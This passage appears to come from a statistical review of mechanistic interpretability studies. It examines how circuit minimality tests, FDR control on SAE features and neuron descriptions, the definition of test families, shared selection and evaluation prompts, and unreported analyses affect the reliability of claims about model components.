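- *Equivalence.* The null hypothesis is that the circuit alone scores higher than the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
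- *Independence.* The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are independent of the full model's scores. The p-value comes from a permutation test.
- *Minimality.* The null hypothesis, for each edge, is that removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges would.

To test minimality, the researchers needed examples of irrelevant edges, so they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded the average absolute change in the score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. For each real edge, they used a binomial test to check whether the share of these reference edges with a smaller effect was significantly below 90%. They divided α = 0.05 by the number of edges tested and called a circuit non-minimal if any edge failed.

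| Circuit | Share of inputs where the circuit beats the model | p-value for independence | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | identical scores | 1.000 | yes |
| Induction (repeating a sequence) | 0.03 | 0.669 | yes |
| Indirect object | 0.24 | 0.01 | no |
| Greater-than (completing a year) | 0.07 | 0.000 | no |
| Docstring (completing code comments) | 0.10 | 0.01 | unclear |

All four circuits from trained models fail the equivalence test, and only the induction circuit passes the independence test. The paper's main results count the docstring circuit as minimal, which contradicts the appendix's report that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges.

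Bonferroni is valid here regardless of how the edges depend on one another. BH would also be valid if every edge of a circuit is compared with the same reference sample. With the prompts fixed, only that sample is random. If more reference edges than usual fall below one real edge's effect, the counts for the other edges tend to rise or stay the same. The p-values therefore satisfy PRDS by design, much like conformal p-values. BH would find at least as many unnecessary edges as Bonferroni, which would make the minimality test harder to pass.

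The direction of the test matters more than the choice between these corrections. A circuit passes when the test rejects none of its edges as unnecessary, so Bonferroni limits false claims that an edge is unnecessary, but not false claims that a circuit is minimal. A stricter correction makes false claims of minimality more likely, and so does a small reference sample. For example, suppose an edge's effect exceeds that of 88% of irrelevant edges, just short of the 90% threshold. With 1,000 reference edges, the number it is expected to exceed is only 2.1 standard deviations below the threshold, which is not significant after correction for even three edges. With 10,000, it is 6.7 standard deviations below. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 reference edges only for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, and both failed.

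The induction circuit's success in the independence test has a similar weakness, because the dataset contains only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real departures. The failures are better supported, because the researchers could remove about 20% of the edges of the indirect-object circuit and about half of those of the greater-than circuit with little or no loss in how well each circuit reproduced the model.

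### BH on a dependence-aware importance score

Guo and colleagues studied SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 11 tasks, such as naming capitals, adding numbers and identifying indirect objects. They randomly assigned 7,063 prompts to selecting features and 1,755 to evaluating them.

To select features, they used a score called FDFI, which is meant to handle correlated inputs. It works in four steps:

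1. Fit a regression that predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from the features' average activations.
2. Transform the activations into uncorrelated coordinates.
3. Estimate the importance φₖ of each coordinate k to the prediction.
4. Give feature l the score Σₖ Lₗₖ²φₖ, where Lₗₖ is the weight of coordinate k in feature l.

They then tested the null hypothesis that each score is zero against the alternative that it is positive, and applied BH at 0.05 within each task. Each task had between 329 and 679 candidate features, depending on the model. BH selected 50 feature-task pairs in GPT-2, 244 and 481 in the Gemma models, and 24 in Llama.

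Because all the terms in the score are nonnegative, its true value is zero only if the feature has no weight on any important coordinate. Correlated features usually have some weight on many coordinates, so few of these null hypotheses are likely to be exactly true. If so, there can be few false discoveries, but a discovery may mean only that the feature correlates with something predictive. In the earlier example of two nearly identical features, A and B would both count as true discoveries, as they do under the marginal null.

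Because the squared weights cannot be negative, the errors in any two features' scores would have a nonnegative correlation if the errors in the estimated φₖ were independent. If the scores were also approximately normal, they would meet the dependence condition, and one-sided BH would be valid in large samples. But all the estimates come from the same regression and the same prompts, so their errors may not be independent. The normal approximation may also be poor when a true score is zero, because zero is at the edge of the possible range.

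The selected features are far from independent. Guo and colleagues measured how well other directions in activation space predict each selected feature's score at the last token. The median variance inflation factor was between 78 and 142, so those directions account for about 99% of the score's variance.

### Why a correct list of associations does not predict interventions

Guo and colleagues proved that even if BH made no errors in this selection, the list would not determine what happens when a researcher changes a feature. Their proof adds a term to the function that turns activations into the model's output. The term is zero at every activation the prompts produce, but it has a slope in some direction in which those activations never vary. All recorded activations and outputs therefore stay the same, as do the correlations, p-values and BH rejections computed from them, while the effect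 of pushing the activation in that direction can take any value, positive or negative.

This situation is normal in their data. They group evaluation prompts by task, answer and length, and no group has more than 11 members, so the activations in a group vary in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation. For a typical selected feature, more than 99.9% of the length of this change lies outside the directions in which the group's activations vary.

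Researchers with access to the model can get the missing information from gradients. Guo and colleagues multiplied the change that an intervention makes to the activations by the gradient of the output, then averaged over prompts. For small changes, the result closely matched the actual effect. For the features selected with BH, the effect per unit of steering was typically only 3 to 5% of what a linear probe predicted from the association.

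They also ablated single features and compared the sign of each actual effect with the two predictions:

| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below the 50% expected from coin flips, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, and in three of the models about 30% of the selected features never fire there. The table therefore understates how often the probe's nonzero predictions had the right sign.

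Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt, which they chose after seeing the overall results. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature with the highest FDFI rank hardly changes that probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403.

However, selecting features by association is not always worse. Ablating whole sets of features on held-out prompts had a larger average effect for the gradient-selected sets than for the FDFI sets in three models, and a smaller one in Gemma-2-2B.

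Dependence also affects a simulation that tested whether noise in the probe could explain the gap. Each of 20,000 simulated datasets assumed that the probe's true prediction equalled the gradient's, and added independent noise for each feature. The median ratio between the two was larger in every simulated dataset than in the real data. But features that share prompts have correlated noise, which makes the median vary more than the simulation allows. For Gemma-2-9B, the observed ratio of 0.028 is less than half the typical simulated value of 0.067, which still points to a real gap, but the 20,000 out of 20,000 result overstates the certainty.

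### FDR control on descriptions of signals

Franco and colleagues traced the per-prompt circuits for the indirect-object task mentioned earlier. In these circuits, a signal is the part of one component's output that lies along a direction which a later head uses to decide where to attend. From 100 prompts, they collected 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B, and tested whether each has a meaning that one can put into words:

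1. Find the 40 short texts that activate the signal most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these texts have in common.
3. Show a second language model 20 of the 40 texts and 20 random ones, and ask whether the description fits each.
4. Use a one-sided Fisher exact test to check whether it accepts the top texts more often than the random ones.

The study controlled the FDR at 5% within each layer and labeled the signals that passed "interpretable". These made up 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The null hypothesis concerns only the description of a signal, so rejecting it does not show that the signal affects the model's answer. The study tested causal effects separately.

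The criterion is also lenient. The paper partly acknowledges this by saying that the criterion separates signal from noise and does not measure the quality of a description. If BH rejects 63% of the hypotheses in a layer, its p-value cut-off is about 0.03, so a description that fits 17 of the 20 top texts and 10 of the 20 random ones passes with a p-value of 0.020.

Positive dependence is more plausible here than in most ablation studies. Similar signals have similar top texts and probably get similar descriptions, so their tests should tend to succeed or fail together, while each signal has its own random texts. The larger problem is that the p-values may be invalid, because the 20 top texts in the test are among the 40 from which the first model wrote the description. A description can describe an accidental similarity among those texts and still pass. Writing the description from half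 of the top texts and testing it on the other half would avoid this.

The texts may not be independent either. Three of the ten top texts that the paper prints for one signal appear to come from the same computer program. A description that fits one of them will probably fit all three, so 20 texts may contain less evidence than the Fisher test assumes.

The same edge is probably counted as a new signal each time it appears in another prompt's circuit. The average circuit for this task has 154 edges in GPT-2 small, so 100 prompts give about 15,400, close to the 13,406 signals tested. The paper's 95% interval for the interpretable share in GPT-2 small, 62 to 64%, is what one gets by treating all these signals as independent. If results from the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.05, the interval would be about 61 to 65%. The wider interval does not change the conclusion, but it would matter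 when comparing two similar shares.

### Which tests belong to one family

A correction applies to a family of tests, and the researcher chooses which tests belong to it. Guo and colleagues treated each task as a family, and Franco and colleagues treated each layer as one. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* treated the whole study as a single family.

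Controlling the FDR in every family does not control it in the combined list. Suppose ten of 11 tasks have no important features, and the other has one, which BH always finds. If the tasks are independent and BH runs at 0.05 in each, 40% of studies will have a false report from at least one of the ten. In those studies, at least half of the combined list is false, so the FDR of the combined list is at least 20%. The problem is smaller when every family has a long list, because a few false reports are then a small share of the total. Franco and colleagues have hundreds or thousands of signals per layer, but the 24 selections for Llama in Guo's study average about two per task.

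Pooling all the tests can make false positives more likely within a single question, because strong results on other questions raise the cut-off. In the study of gene-activity models, 63 of the 95 p-values remain significant, so BH's cut-off is about 0.033. If one question in such a study involved ten independent tests and no real effects, at least one test would pass in about 29% of studies. The FDR guarantee covers the 63 results together, but not the subset on head ablation, which some readers may care about most.

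*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* groups its tests by the claim they support, which is sensible because the error rate then applies to the same set of tests from which the reader draws a conclusion. Of its 16 main results, seven were significant before Holm correction and six after. The result that lost significance was a negative control, a case where the score should not have detected anything.

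Under this rule, the family in a component study should contain every component that could have appeared in the claim. A study that reports important heads anywhere in GPT-2 small needs a family of all 144 heads, even if it ran the tests layer by layer. If a study makes a separate claim about each task, separate families are reasonable, but a count of important features over all tasks then needs its own correction.

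### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Suppose none of the 144 heads has any effect and their test statistics are independent. A researcher picks the five heads with the largest statistics, which average about 2.2. If the researcher tests these five as a group on the same prompts, the result is about 4.8 standard errors above zero, with a nominal p-value below one in a million, even though the expected result on new prompts is zero.

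Huang, and Guo and colleagues, both avoided this by selecting and evaluating on different prompts. But the benefit of a split depends on what the two sets share. Guo and colleagues assigned prompts at random, so the same templates and countries occur in both sets. The indirect-object task has seven templates, with 1,605 prompts for selection and 391 for evaluation.

A component's effect could average zero over all possible templates but vary between them, so that effects within a template have a correlation of 0.1. Its average effects in the two halves would then have a correlation of about 0.91, because both halves contain the same seven templates. A component selected for a large effect in the first half would nearly always replicate in the second, even though its effect would disappear with new templates. A claim about indirect-object sentences in general therefore needs a split that keeps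 each template in only one half.

### Searches that the correction does not count

A researcher may try several layers, output measures and ablation methods before settling on an analysis. With 12 layers, three measures and two methods, there are 72 possible analyses. If no component has an effect and the analyses are independent, there is about a 97.5% chance that BH at 0.05 reports an effect in at least one of them. Analyses of the same model are correlated, which lowers this figure, but correcting only the published analysis does not account for the others the researcher tried.

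In a study by Makou and colleagues, one such choice determined whether a result was significant. They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one by one if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. Some edges appeared only in circuits for one word-frequency band, and these improved accuracy slightly more on their own band than on others. The difference was significant in all five models (p ≤ 0.028) when missing edges carried activations from an altered prompt, but in none (p ≥ 0.093) when they carried average activations. Had they reported only the first method, they could have presented the difference as evidence of specialised circuits. They reported both, along with a third method that also showed no consistent advantage, and concluded that the difference probably came from the method.

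No correction to the published p-values can account for analyses that researchers tried but did not report. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the analysis in advance or reporting everything they tried. Guo and colleagues list which analyses they specified before seeing the results and which they added later, such as the comparison of feature sets on held-out prompts.

### When large effects and replication are enough

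Formal error control arguably matters little when effects are large, hold on new prompts and replicate. Huang's study is a good test of this argument. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words. Huang used 100 prompts to rank all 144 heads by the effect of removing them, then used another 100 to measure the effect for the top five.

Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 on the new prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.353 to 0.474. This effect is about 13 standard errors from zero, while a Bonferroni correction for all of the roughly 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144 would require only 6.4. No correction would change the conclusion that these heads matter for this task as a group.

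Huang's own p-value is less convincing. Huang compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five and found none with as large an effect, which gives the minimum possible p-value of 0.001. The test ignores the correlation between heads because it draws random heads while keeping the prompts fixed. Suppose all heads are null and have the earlier weights of 0.6 and −0.6 on prompt difficulty. If selection on the first set of prompts happens to pick five heads with positive weights, their effects will rise and fall together on new prompts too. A nominal 5% test of this kind would then give a false positive in about 14% of studies. The interval from 0.353 to 0.474 does not have this weakness, because Huang computed it by resampling prompts.

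The argument fails for another question in the same study, whether the five heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Huang found a difference of 0.139 (p = 0.078), which fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger rerun that Huang had committed to beforehand. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so removing them may disrupt many tasks. The large, stable effect therefore supports only the broader claim, not that the heads matter more for copying.

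Like large effects, large numbers of significant results can rule out multiple testing as the explanation for a finding. Makou and colleagues tested every neuron for a difference between word-frequency bands at a threshold of 0.01, and describe no correction for these tests. Between 62 and 68% of the neurons passed, depending on the model. If the p-values are valid, at most 1% of all neurons pass falsely on average, under any dependence, so multiple testing cannot explain the result, although invalid p-values could. Each band's sequences draw on only 703 words, so an average word appears at least 34 times in 1,500 sequences. A neuron that responds to a few particular words may then differ between bands without responding to frequency. Treating sequences as independent would make such differences look more certain than they are.

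Replication can also be informative without p-values. Makou and colleagues extracted each circuit three times, with new words and sequences. Of the edges that occurred in every frequency band, 93 to 98% appeared in all three extractions, compared with only 1 to 2% of edges specific to one band. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since an edge that ACDC selects rarely is likely to be both band-specific and unstable. Still, a single extraction would have been a poor basis for claims about individual band-specific edges. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only edges that most extractions select, but this rule has no known error rate.

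When a study screens many components for weak effects, the replication also needs a correction for multiple testing. If none of 24,576 features has an effect and a researcher tests each at 5% on two independent sets of prompts, about 61 features will pass both times on average. The researcher can avoid this by selecting a short list on the first set and applying Bonferroni only to that list on the second, as in the earlier example with 32 heads. This works under any dependence between features, as long as the second set is independent of the first at the level of the claim.
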